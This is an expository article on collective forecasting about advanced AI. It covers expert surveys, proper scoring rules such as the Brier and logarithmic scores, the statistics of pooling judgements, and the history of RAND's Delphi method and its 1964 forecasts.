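# Collective forecasting and deliberation about advanced AI: from open discussion to expert panels

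## What is being forecast and how forecasts are judged

Collective forecasting is the practice of asking many people about an uncertain event and combining their answers into one estimate. Governments, companies and researchers use it when they cannot calculate what they need to know, as with advanced artificial intelligence (AI). For example, a legislature has to decide how soon a safety law should take effect, and a company has to decide how much to spend on controlling the models it builds. Both decisions depend on when machines will match people at most kinds of work and how likely a disaster is. There is no accepted theory for calculating either. Researchers have built models of AI progress, but their most important inputs are guesses, so people who disagree about the answer also disagree about the inputs.

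People therefore have to rely on judgement. They have pooled their judgements through open argument, anonymous questionnaires, betting, scored contests and surveys of experts. Most of these methods began as attempts to fix problems with an earlier one. We need to know what people are asking and what would count as a good answer before we can compare the methods.

### The questions

Questions about AI vary widely in how soon anyone can check the answer. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and forecasters with strong records, has included questions about both the near and distant future.

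Forecasts about benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for measuring AI systems, are the easiest to check. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, publishes a benchmark that measures how long a software task can be, in hours of a human expert's time, before a model's success rate drops below 80%. In April 2026 the record was 1.5 hours. The median forecast among LEAP's expert panellists was that it would be 3.4 hours at the end of the year, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's model Mythos.

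The same survey included a question about human-level AI, under the name artificial general intelligence (AGI). To qualify, a system must be on commercial sale and must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The median year among superforecasters, people selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting contests, was 2047.

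It is easy to misread "2050" here as the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. The date assumes that AGI arrives this century at all. Half of 80% is 40%, so the experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is nearer 40%, and their even-odds date falls somewhere between 2050 and 2065. (This is rough, since the medians of a group need not multiply exactly.)

Questions about catastrophe cover the longest time spans. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes a later round of the panel, in which experts forecast the chance of an AI-related disaster that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of one by 2100 at 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if by then it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

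The obvious difficulty with the AGI and catastrophe questions is how far ahead they look. A forecaster looking eight months ahead can extend a recent trend and allow for a surprise or two, but nobody can do that for 2100, because wars, laws, recessions and inventions will intervene, and each will change the effect of the next.

There is also no close precedent. A weather forecaster can at least look up how often it has rained at this time of year, but no such record exists for the arrival of machines that can do most human work. People therefore reason from looser comparisons, and they disagree about which one to use. LEAP asked its panel to place the impact of AI in 2040 on the statistician Nate Silver's scale, where electricity is level 8, agriculture is level 9 and the rise of humans is level 10. The Forecasting Research Institute found that experts, on average, gave level 8 a 35% chance,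 level 9 24% and level 10 11%. People who start from electricity will reach very different views about catastrophe from those who start from the rise of humans, even before they consider any facts about AI.

Forecasts are also hard to judge when their terms are undefined. The *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ended its 2026 list of nine predictions for the coming year with "AGI 2027" and gave no definition. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone will score that prediction. The question is fair because the report scores its own predictions. It counted two of the previous year's ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. Without a definition, two honest readers could look at the same systems in late 2027 and reach opposite verdicts. Lee also points out that the AI Futures Project, another forecasting group, gives dates for something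 narrower, an AI that can replace human programmers inside an AI laboratory. Its dates and LEAP's refer to different things, even when headlines compare them.

Even a perfectly worded question may resolve too late to be useful. LEAP's question about 2100, for example, will resolve after most of the people who answered it have died. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) describe a trade-off between rigour and relevance. Questions about next year resolve quickly but may have little to do with the danger, while the questions most relevant to policy can take decades to resolve, by which time it may be too late to act. They add that delay affects the forecasts themselves. In Tetlock's earlier research, people who did not expect to learn soon how accurate they had been made bolder forecasts and relied more on their favourite theories. One response is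 to resolve the question by a panel's later opinion, as LEAP does for AGI.

### From a forecast to a score

A probability forecast gives the likelihood of an event as a number from 0 to 1 or a percentage. A single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. If someone gives an event a 70% chance and it does not happen, they may have judged badly, or the forecast may have been sound, since events with a 70% chance do not happen about three times in ten.

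Before a forecast can be scored, someone has to decide what happened, using criteria fixed in advance. This decision is called the question's resolution. LEAP asked when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June 2026, days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute ruled that this did not count because the models had already been released. If judges were free to stretch the criteria to count near misses, they could also stretch them to favor forecasters they know. Even carefully worded questions sometimes have to be thrown out. FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* estimates that Metaculus, a well-curated forecasting website, annuls roughly 8% of its questions for ambiguity or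 other faults.

Once enough questions have resolved, we can check calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, events they gave a 70% chance happened about 70% of the time. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau published such a check in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), using 85 forecasts of rain. It rained half the time when the forecasters gave rain a chance of 80% or more, and 7% of the time when they gave it less than 20%. They could tell wet days from dry ones, but their high probabilities were much too high. A far larger check, published in 2026, covered about a million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms, including Metaculus. Tabarrok (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, quotes its main finding that events with a forecast of p% happened about p%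 of the time, although a finer analysis found systematic errors in some highly consequential areas.

Forecasts can be well calibrated and still useless. If it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Useful forecasts must also be closer to 100% on days when it rains and closer to 0% on days when it doesn't. Brier wanted a single score that would reward both qualities. He also worried that forecasters were "playing the system" by giving whatever forecast would earn a good score.

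His answer, now known as the Brier score, is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A perfect forecast gets 0, the worst possible gets 1, and a forecast of 50% gets 0.25 whatever happens. (Brier himself added up the gaps for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles every figure, and some authors still use his scale from 0 to 2.)

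Suppose two forecasters, Ana and Ben, give probabilities for three events in the coming year, and only one of the events, a model release, happens.

| Event | Outcome | Ana's forecast | Ana's penalty | Ben's forecast | Ben's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company releases a new model | 1 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 1.0 | 0.00 |
| A model passes a set benchmark score | 0 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| A bill on AI becomes law | 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
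| Average | | | 0.14 | | 0.27 |

Ben came closer than Ana on two of the three events but has the worse score, because squaring the errors gives his one confident mistake so much weight. He would have scored better by forecasting 50% for all three events.

Could Ana have gained by saying something she did not believe? Her real belief about the benchmark was 60%. Suppose she announces some other number, r. By her own lights there is a 0.6 chance that the event happens and costs her (1 − r)², and a 0.4 chance that it does not and costs her r². Her expected penalty is

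0.6(1 − r)² + 0.4r² = 0.24 + (r − 0.6)².

The second term is zero when r is 0.6 and positive everywhere else. If she reports her true belief of 60%, her expected penalty is 0.24. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) derives the same figure for a belief of 60%. If she reports 90% instead, her expected penalty rises to 0.33. For any belief p, the expected penalty is p(1 − p) + (r − p)², so the best report is always the true belief.

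A scoring rule with this feature is strictly proper. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) defines a rule as proper if no report has a better expected score than the true probability, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. Many natural-looking rules are not strictly proper. If the penalty were the gap itself rather than its square, Ana would expect to lose 0.48 by saying 60% and only 0.40 by saying 100%, so she would have an incentive to exaggerate. *Forecasting* (2020) notes that managers use such linear rules anyway. A rule that scores only whether the forecast was on the right side of 50% is proper but not strictly so, since it treats 51% and 99% alike.

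The first term in the general formula, p(1 − p), is the penalty that even an ideal forecaster should expect. It is 0.25 for a coin toss and less than 0.05 for an event with a 5% chance. A low Brier score may therefore mean only that the questions were easy, so a comparison between two people is fair only if they answered the same questions. They also need to answer many, since three events give almost no evidence about whether Ana is better than Ben. FutureSearch estimates that it takes more than 1,000 hard questions to separate a good forecaster from a great one statistically.

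The Brier score barely distinguishes between very small probabilities. If a disaster has a 1% chance and a forecaster says 0.1%, the forecast is too low by a factor of ten, but this adds less than 0.0001 to the expected penalty. Karger and colleagues therefore recommend the logarithmic score for questions about existential risk. This score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, and like the Brier score, it is strictly proper. If the disaster occurs, a forecast of 1% scores −4.6, a forecast of 0.1% scores −6.9, and a forecast of zero scores minus infinity, which no later score can offset.

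Some scholars would go further and drop proper scoring for such questions, because they consider underestimating a threat to humanity a much worse mistake than overestimating it. Karger and colleagues disagree, arguing that a rule that penalized underestimates more heavily would lead forecasters to inflate their numbers. Readers would then not know whether a figure was what the forecaster believed or an attempt to urge caution. They would have forecasters report what they believe and let policymakers decide how much caution the stakes call for. This seems right, since policymakers can allow for caution themselves but cannot easily correct a number that forecasters have already inflated.

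### Deliberation and aggregation

A group can produce a forecast in two ways. In deliberation, people exchange reasons and may then change their estimates. Aggregation combines separate estimates into one by a rule and needs no conversation. If three people expect AGI in 2030, 2040 and 2110, the median is 2040 and the mean is 2060, so the choice of rule alone can shift the answer by twenty years. If the three talk first, the person who said 2110 may move to 2060 because of a good argument or because the other two are more senior, and the rule treats the new estimate the same way in either case.

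The methods in the table below combine the two to different degrees. In a Delphi study, participants give anonymous estimates over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Expert elicitation is a formal procedure for getting numerical estimates, and their uncertainty, from specialists. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. In a forecasting tournament, participants give probabilities on the same questions and receive scores.

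| Method | Do participants exchange reasons? | Does accuracy earn a reward? | How does the group answer form? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open discussion | Yes, face to face or in public writing | No | By consensus or vote, or no single answer forms |
| Delphi | Yes, anonymously, through the organisers' summaries | Usually not | Median of the final round |
| Expert elicitation | In some versions, with a moderator | Usually not, though some versions give more weight to experts who do well on test questions | Average, weighted average or negotiated estimate |
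| Prediction market | Not as part of the method; traders see the price | Yes, in real or play money | Market price |
| Forecasting tournament | In some, within teams or in written comments | Yes, through scores, rankings or prizes | Median, average or a weighted formula |
| Survey | No | Usually not | Median or mean of the answers |

Organisers also borrow steps from one method to improve another. For their proposed tournaments on existential risk, Karger and colleagues suggest that each team member write down an estimate and their reasons before the team talks, a step taken from Delphi.

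## The early case for pooling and open discussion, to 1945

The case for asking many people is much older than these methods. Condorcet and Galton argued that combining people's answers tends to cancel their individual mistakes. Aristotle and Mill argued that people who exchange reasons can correct and complete one another's views. Hayek argued that the knowledge behind many decisions is spread among too many people for any one of them to hold it all. These arguments have different premises, so a group can meet the conditions of one and fail those of another.

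### Counting votes

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, applied probability theory to majority votes in a 1785 book. He wanted to give citizens enough assurance that a group's decisions are correct, as Swetz and Barnett explain in *Condorcet on the Application of Probability to Voting* (2020). A jury is the clearest case, because the defendant is guilty or innocent regardless of what the jurors think.

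In its modern form, Condorcet's jury theorem has three premises:

- The group chooses between two answers, and one of them is correct.
- Every member has the same probability, p, of voting for the correct answer, and p is greater than one half.
- The votes are independent, so learning that one member voted correctly tells us nothing about the others.

It follows that a majority's chance of being right rises with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 100%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* compares the votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. After many tosses, the share that are correct settles near p, which is above one half.

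The chance that exactly k of n voters are right is C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. Adding this up for every k above n/2 gives the chance that the majority is right.

| Chance that each voter is right | Majority of 11 is right | Majority of 101 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 98% |
| 40% | 25% | 2% |

The bottom row shows the same theorem in reverse. If each person is right slightly less than half the time, the majority of a large group is almost certain to be wrong. Condorcet knew this, and Urken (2008), in *Grokking Condorcet's 1785 Essai*, notes that Condorcet repeatedly ranked the competence of voters above every other feature of a voting system. Nobody has a track record that would show which row applies to a question such as whether machines will do most human work by 2050.

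The premise of independence is hard to satisfy. A secret ballot stops jurors from copying one another, but they have still heard the same witnesses, and a convincing liar can mislead them all. Suppose the evidence points the right way in three trials out of four, when each juror is right 70% of the time, and is misleading in the fourth, when each is right only 30% of the time. Each juror is right 60% of the time overall, but a majority of 101 jurors is right in about 75% of trials, instead of the 98% expected if their votes were independent, and a larger jury would do no better. The Stanford Encyclopedia sets out a revised theorem with this kind of ceiling, in which even a huge group is only as reliable as its shared evidence. Condorcet also considered how members of an assembly influence each other's votes, though Urken points out that Keith Baker's English translation for students omits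 Condorcet's summary of that part.

Forecasters usually need a number, which a vote between two answers does not give them. The statistician Francis Galton tested numerical judgement using a competition at a livestock show in Plymouth, where visitors paid sixpence to guess how much an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing, and the best guesses won prizes. In *Vox Populi*, Galton (1907) analysed 787 legible entries and reported that their median, 1,207 pounds, was closer to the true weight of 1,198 than he had expected from a democratic judgement.

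Galton's figures for the median guess and the ox's weight were both slightly wrong. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went back to Galton's worksheets and found that the median was 1,208 pounds and the ox weighed 1,197. The mean guess was also 1,197, so it was correct to the nearest pound. Only one of the 787 competitors did as well.

The perfect score took some luck, but not much. The guesses had a standard deviation of 61.9 pounds. If their errors were independent and centred on the truth, the mean of 787 guesses would typically miss by 61.9/√787, or about two pounds. The crowd's accuracy therefore depended on having almost no shared tendency to guess too high or too low. Its members may have been unusually well trained. Galton likened the average competitor to the average voter, but Perry-Coste (1907), in *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum*,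 replied that most people who entered such contests were probably butchers, farmers and others whose work with cattle required them to judge the meat on a living animal. Butchers also soon find out when they have misjudged an animal, a kind of practice that people who forecast the arrival of human-level AI have never had.

### Exchanging reasons

Condorcet and Galton combined judgements that people had already formed. Aristotle, more than two thousand years earlier, considered what happens when people meet. He compared the many to a feast to which everyone contributes, which can be better than a dinner that one person pays for. He argued that each person has some good judgement, that different people understand different parts of a matter, and that together they understand the whole.

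The last step of Aristotle's argument is weak because he did not explain how the parts come together. He also doubted that the argument holds for every crowd, and Hatzistavrou (2021), in *Aristotle on the Authority of the Many*, reads him as arguing that only some multitudes are superior to the few best citizens. Aristotle himself raised the objection that only a physician can judge a physician's work. He answered that in some arts the user is a better judge than the maker. For example, the person who lives in a house may know its faults better than the builder.

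John Stuart Mill (1859), in *On Liberty*, explained more fully how discussion improves opinion. He argued against suppressing unpopular views, starting from the premise that anyone can be wrong, including a whole society. But people can correct their mistakes "by discussion and experience", and they need both because the meaning of facts is rarely clear until people argue about them. He added that rival opinions often each contain part of the truth, and that people who never hear a belief challenged forget the reasons for it. He concluded that we may treat an opinion as true for practical purposes only if everyone has been free to refute it and nobody has succeeded.

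Mill was not writing about forecasts, and only part of his argument applies to events that nobody can check yet. His point about partial truths does apply. One forecaster may know how quickly computer chips are improving and another how slowly hospitals adopt new tools, and a forecast of when medicine will be automated depends on both. Mill's demand that people learn the opposing case from someone who believes it also applies. A forecaster who says 2035 but cannot explain why a capable colleague says 2080 has little reason to be confident in the earlier date.

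Experience cannot correct forecasts about advanced AI, at least not in time. This also weakens Mill's test of surviving refutation. The claim that human-level AI will arrive by 2050 can survive every debate held before 2050, since no fact available today could disprove it. Critics today can refute only the reasons given for it, such as a false statement about past progress or an invalid inference. Debate can therefore remove bad arguments for a forecast, but two careful people may still disagree because each relies on a premise that only future events can settle.

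Mill also conceded that free discussion often makes partisans more sectarian, because they reject a truth more violently when an opponent states it. He expected the benefit to go to "the calmer and more disinterested bystander". If he was right, it makes sense to ask the audience rather than the debaters for a probability after a debate about AI.

Mill and Condorcet would also have disagreed about majority voting, which requires people to be right more often than not on their own. Mill thought that on any matter that is not self-evident, ninety-nine people in a hundred are incapable of judging. A majority vote among such people is worth very little, but discussion could still help, provided they can recognise a good argument when the hundredth person makes it.

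### Knowledge that no one person holds

The economist Friedrich Hayek was concerned with knowledge that never comes up in debate at all. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued against planning an economy from the centre. His argument runs as follows:

1. A good plan depends on what he called the knowledge of particular circumstances of time and place, for example that a machine is standing idle or a ship is sailing half empty.
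2. No single mind has all of this knowledge. It exists only as scattered, incomplete and often contradictory pieces in the minds of many people.
3. Nobody can send it to a central office as statistics, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in ways that matter to the decision. The circumstances also keep changing.
4. The people on the spot must therefore make the decisions. But they also need to know how their choices fit with everyone else's.
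5. Prices can tell them this in a very compressed form.

In Hayek's example, the price of tin rises because a mine has closed or someone has found a profitable new use for the metal. People who use tin then economise or switch to substitutes. Almost none of them know which of the two events happened, and they do not need to. The idea that prices can convey information in this way later inspired economists to set up markets solely for forecasting.

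Hayek's argument applies only partly to AI. He allowed that well-chosen experts may be in the best position to command scientific knowledge, although he added that this only moves the difficulty to choosing the experts. Much of the knowledge that bears on AI progress is scientific, but some is local, and a panel of professors will miss it. For example, an engineer may know that an expensive training run gave disappointing results, or an office manager may know that the staff have stopped using a new tool.

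Another limit, which Hayek had no reason to discuss, is that a price can gather only what somebody already knows. When tin becomes scarce, some people know of the shortage directly, but nobody today has direct knowledge of conditions in 2050. A market or survey about the distant future can still combine people's theories, but it has far less local knowledge to collect.

### How much averaging helps

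We can say precisely how much a group gains by averaging its numerical estimates. Call the true value t, the estimates x₁ to xₙ, and their average m. Each person's error has two parts:

xᵢ − t = (xᵢ − m) + (m − t).

Squaring both sides gives

(xᵢ − t)² = (xᵢ − m)² + 2(xᵢ − m)(m − t) + (m − t)².

Now average this over all the people. The middle term disappears, because the gaps between the estimates and their own average add up to zero. Rearranging what remains gives

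(m − t)² = average of (xᵢ − t)² − average of (xᵢ − m)².

The squared error of the average equals the average squared error of the individuals minus the spread of their estimates. Since the spread cannot be negative, the average is never worse than the individuals are on average, though it can be worse than the best of them. In Galton's contest, the average squared error was 61.9², about 3,830, and the spread was the same, so the squared error of the average was zero.

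If AGI arrives in 2050, the three people who expected it in 2030, 2040 and 2110 will be off by 20, 10 and 60 years, and their average squared error will be about 1,367. The average squared distance of their forecasts from the mean forecast, 2060, is about 1,267. The difference is 100, the square of the mean's ten-year error.

A group does not necessarily gain by seeking out disagreement for its own sake, because more spread helps only if the individual errors do not grow by as much. If the third person had said 2060 instead of 2110, the spread would have fallen to about 156, but the mean would have missed by less than seven years instead of ten.

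### Shared errors

The identity holds for any set of estimates, but it cannot tell us in advance how large the group's error will be. For that we need to know how far people's errors go together. Suppose that each of n judges has an error that is zero on average and has variance σ², and that the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ. The variance of the group's average is the sum of n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ², divided by n²:

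[nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²]/n² = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

When ρ is positive, we can treat each error as the sum of a part that everyone shares, with variance ρσ², and a private part, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging over more people shrinks the private part towards zero but does not change the shared part.

With a hundred judges and a correlation of 0.3, the variance is 0.307σ². About three independent judges (1/0.307) would be equally accurate. The table gives the equivalent number of independent judges for other cases.

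| Number of judges | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| Unlimited | No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

This is a serious problem for surveys of AI experts, who read many of the same papers, look at the same benchmark charts and learn the same ways of thinking about progress. A misleading chart, if popular, will mislead most of them in the same direction. Nobody can measure the correlation of their errors about 2050 until the outcome is known, but a correlation of zero is implausible. If it is 0.3, asking a thousand experts instead of ten improves accuracy less than adding one independent judge would. The larger survey measures the field's beliefs more precisely, but those beliefs could still be wrong about when AGI will arrive.

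Agreement among the experts does not rule out a shared error, because such an error moves all their estimates together without changing their spread. An organiser does better to look for people who learned about the subject in different ways. Suppose the hundred judges come from two groups of fifty, and their errors have a correlation of 0.3 within each group and none between the groups. Their average is then about as accurate as that of six independent judges, instead of three. In principle, errors could also be negatively correlated and offset one another, but the Stanford Encyclopedia describes this as rare.

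A less accurate second group can still be worth consulting, provided that it makes different mistakes. Giving the two groups equal weight then improves on the first group alone as long as the variance of the second group's average is less than three times that of the first group's average.

### Diversity and ability

Lu Hong and Scott Page made the bolder claim in 2004 that a diverse group of problem-solvers can beat a group of the best individuals. In their simulation, solvers searched for the highest of 2,000 random values arranged in a circle. Each solver could jump ahead by any of three fixed distances, and stopped when none of them led to a higher value. Team members took turns, each starting where the last had stopped. A team of ten solvers drawn at random did slightly better on average than a team of the ten best, who used similar jumps and tended to get stuck in the same places.

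Hong and Page also proved a theorem to this effect, which drew the sharpest criticism. It assumes that no solver always finds the best answer alone, but that wherever one solver gets stuck short of it, some other solver can make progress. The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that these assumptions come close to assuming the conclusion. When the pool of candidates is large enough, the team of "best" solvers consists of copies of a single solver who sometimes gets stuck, while a large random team includes every type of solver and so cannot get stuck. She also found an easily repaired error in the theorem as stated, and argued that the simulation showed the value of randomness, not diversity.

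The philosopher Daniel Singer replied in 2019 that diversity does explain the simulation's result, and that choosing people at random is one way to get diversity. But Singer, Patrick Grim and colleagues found that the result depends on the type of problem. When they made the values less random, so that a method that works well in one place tends to work well elsewhere, teams of the best individuals could do better. Thompson's criticism of the theorem seems right, but the simulation still shows that diverse teams can do better in some kinds of search.

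Forecasting differs from the task Hong and Page studied. Their solvers could see at once whether a new position was better than the old one, so a bad suggestion did the team no harm. A panel forecasting 2050 cannot check whether a member's suggestion has moved it closer to the truth. Correlated errors provide a better argument for diversity on such a panel. That argument supports a weaker claim, but it does not require this check.

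### What discussion does to errors

Discussion can change both the size of people's errors and the correlation between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes deliberation as the sharing of sources, so that after a good discussion each person's judgement draws on evidence that only some of them had before. This makes their judgements more alike, but it need not make the group less accurate. Suppose nine people have independent estimates, each with error variance σ², so that their average has variance σ²/9. If they share all their evidence and weigh it properly, each of them can work out that average alone. Their errors are then identical, but the group is as accurate as before, and each member's estimate is now as accurate as the group's.

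But people often pass on their conclusions without the evidence, and the first or most senior speaker can have too much influence, as later experiments on social influence showed. Suppose the other eight each move halfway towards the first speaker's estimate. Each of them is then averaging two independent estimates, so their individual error variance falls from σ² to σ²/2, and they have good reason to think that the conversation helped. But the average of all nine estimates now gives the first speaker ten times the weight of anyone else, and its error variance triples from σ²/9 to σ²/3.

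## The Delphi method at RAND, 1948–1975

In the late 1940s the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California that advised the US Air Force, began looking for ways to combine expert opinions without letting one speaker sway the rest. Its advice often depended on things nobody could calculate, such as which weapons other countries would have in twenty years. In one early project, researchers combined the published tips of horse-racing experts, because those forecasts could be checked within a day.

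Norman Dalkey (1969) recalls in *The Delphi Method* that this early work dealt mainly with the statistics of pooling estimates. Well-informed people made slightly better predictions than others, but the advantage largely vanished once RAND combined everyone's estimates. In 1953 Dalkey and the mathematician Olaf Helmer added a step in which they showed experts a summary of the group's answers and asked the same questions again. Their paper *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* later described a trial in which seven specialists estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cripple American arms production. The procedure was named after the Greek oracle, though Dalkey thought the name misleading because there was little oracular about the method.

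### Why RAND avoided committees

Dalkey gives three reasons not to consult experts in the usual way, by putting them in a room together. The person who talks most has the most influence, although talkativeness has very little to do with knowledge. Much of the conversation serves the interests of individual members or the group and has no bearing on the problem. People also feel pressure to conform, as the psychologist Solomon Asch had shown in experiments. Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, add that people are reluctant to abandon an opinion after stating it in public.

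RAND also needed a reason to trust opinion, which Helmer and Rescher (1959) supplied in *On the Epistemology of the Inexact Sciences*. In an exact science such as astronomy, explanation and prediction have the same logical structure, so the laws that explain last year's eclipse also predict next year's. Helmer and the philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued that this symmetry does not hold in engineering, medicine and most of the social sciences. For example, an experienced doctor may correctly predict that a patient will recover without being able to derive the prediction from any law. Aligica and Herritt (2009), in *Epistemology, Social Technology, and Expert Judgement*, stress the importance Helmer gave to local, tacit and personal knowledge. Hayek had a similar view of economic knowledge, but Helmer wanted to collect such knowledge through questionnaires rather than prices.

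The argument shows that a prediction can be reasonable without a theory behind it, but not that any particular expert predicts well. Nobody in 1959 had watched a society automate its offices, so experts predicting the results lacked the kind of experience a doctor gains from watching many patients recover or die.

Gordon and Helmer had a more practical defence. Governments already relied on intuition to plan schools, cities and weapons decades ahead, so Gordon and Helmer argued that planners would do better to collect guesses systematically from people who knew the subject, and that even a slight improvement would be worth having.

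### How a Delphi works

A typical Delphi has the following steps:

1. The organisers send every member of a panel the same questions. The members answer separately, and none of them learns who gave which answer.
2. The organisers calculate the median answer and the quartiles. A quarter of the answers lie below the lower quartile and a quarter lie above the upper quartile, so the range between the two contains the middle half.
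3. They send these figures to the panel and ask everyone to answer again. Members whose answers fall outside the middle half also give their reasons.
4. The organisers summarise the reasons, without names, and send them out with the new median and quartiles.
5. Everyone reconsiders and answers once more. The median of the last round is the group's forecast.

Members of a Delphi panel don't have to agree, unlike members of a committee that must produce a single recommendation. The panel's answers may still vary widely in the last round, and each one counts towards the median.

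The organisers have a good deal of power. They write the questions, decide which arguments to pass on, and judge when the answers are close enough to stop. A panel member who suspects that the organisers have summarised an argument badly cannot explain it directly to the other members.

### The 1964 forecasts

Theodore Gordon and Helmer made the method famous with forecasts that reached fifty years ahead. They approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Of these, 35 worked at RAND and another 7 were RAND consultants. The outsiders included the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke. Six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each received four questionnaires about two months apart.

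The science panel began with an open question about which inventions were both urgently needed and feasible within fifty years. The members' answers produced a list of 49 possibilities. In the second round, members spread their probability for each one across a series of periods, and Gordon and Helmer used these figures to work out the year by which each member gave it an even chance. They announced a consensus where the answers were close, and sent some of the remaining items back with a request for reasons. The table follows two of these items, with the middle half of the answers in brackets.

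| Development | Second round | Third round | Fourth round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical control over heredity | 1993 (1982–2033) | 2000 (1989–2015) | 2000 (1990–2010) |
| Wide use of drugs to change personality | 2050 (1984–2050) | 2000 (1980–2033) | 1983 (1980–2000) |

The forecast date for personality drugs moved by 67 years, but the organisers had also changed the question. They replaced "popular use of personality control drugs" with widespread and socially accepted use of non-narcotic drugs, other than alcohol, to produce specific changes in personality. Some of the early disagreement was probably about what the words meant.

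Gordon and Helmer also reworded the question closest to today's debate about advanced AI. The automation panel first considered when computers would become "the most significant intelligence on earth", and at least a quarter of the answers were "never". Gordon and Helmer then asked instead when a machine would be able to understand standard IQ tests and score above 150. The median answer was 1995, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1985 to 2025. For the last round they added that understanding meant only the ability to respond to questions printed in English, perhaps with diagrams. The median moved to 1990, and the middle half narrowed to 1984–2000.

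They presented this as an example of how clearer wording can produce agreement. It did, but it also changed the forecast from when a machine would be the most significant intelligence on earth to when one could answer test questions, which could happen long before.

The panel members gave reasons as well as dates. Most thought the IQ machine was at least twenty years away, while a minority expected it sooner because they thought researchers would have solved general pattern recognition by then. Most expected computers to interpret medical symptoms within 25 years. A minority objected that bacteria and viruses adapt, so doctors would have to keep revising the rules for automated diagnosis.

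### How the forecasts turned out

Gordon and Helmer charted the automation forecasts in order of their median dates and gave exact years for some in the text. Automatic language translation with correct grammar falls between forecasts for 1974 and 1979, and automated interpretation of medical symptoms falls between forecasts for 1979 and 1990.

| Development | Panel's median date | What happened |
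|---|---|---|
| Language translation with correct grammar | 1974–1979 | Canada used a machine to translate weather bulletins from 1977; fluent general translation spread after 2016 |
| Automated interpretation of medical symptoms | 1979–1990 | Programs did well in narrow areas in the 1970s; US regulators first let an AI system diagnose an eye disease without a specialist's reading in 2018 |
| Machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | Systems that could take such tests in ordinary printed form arrived in the 2020s |

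The panel's forecast for translation was about four decades too early, if translation means coping with any ordinary text, and its forecast for the IQ test was about three decades too early. On a generous reading that counts the weather bulletins, the translation forecast could be called correct. The medical forecast is even harder to score, because the panel never settled how many symptoms a computer had to interpret, or how well. Gordon and Helmer admitted that perhaps a majority of their questions were ambiguous, and that they had asked for exact dates for developments that were bound to be gradual.

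The last round on the IQ machine made the forecast worse. The middle half of the answers had extended to 2025 in the previous round, but the panel narrowed it to end in 2000, which excluded the dates nearest the truth. A planner who read the final range as a measure of uncertainty would have been much too confident.

The population panel's forecast implied about 5.1 billion people in 2000, when the true number was about 6.1 billion. Bauman (2020) points out in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* that the panel expected 8 billion by 2100, but the world had already reached 7.8 billion in 2020. The space forecasts included a permanent base on the Moon by 1984. The forecast for chemical control over heredity was much more accurate. Its median year was 2000, when French doctors reported that gene therapy had restored the immune systems of infants with an inherited disorder. There were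 too few forecasts on each subject, and their wording was too loose, to establish how accurate Delphi is over decades. But the results do show that a large shared error can remain after several rounds of expert opinion.

Oscar Firschein, Martin Fischler and colleagues used the Delphi method to survey AI specialists for *Forecasting and Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Society* (1973). They asked about specific products, such as an automatic diagnostician and a robot chauffeur, and how each would affect society. Such products are easier to recognise when they arrive than "the most significant intelligence on earth". But a panel drawn entirely from one small field is prone to shared errors. Most later polls of AI researchers asked each person only once, without Delphi's feedback between rounds.

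### Testing Delphi against discussion

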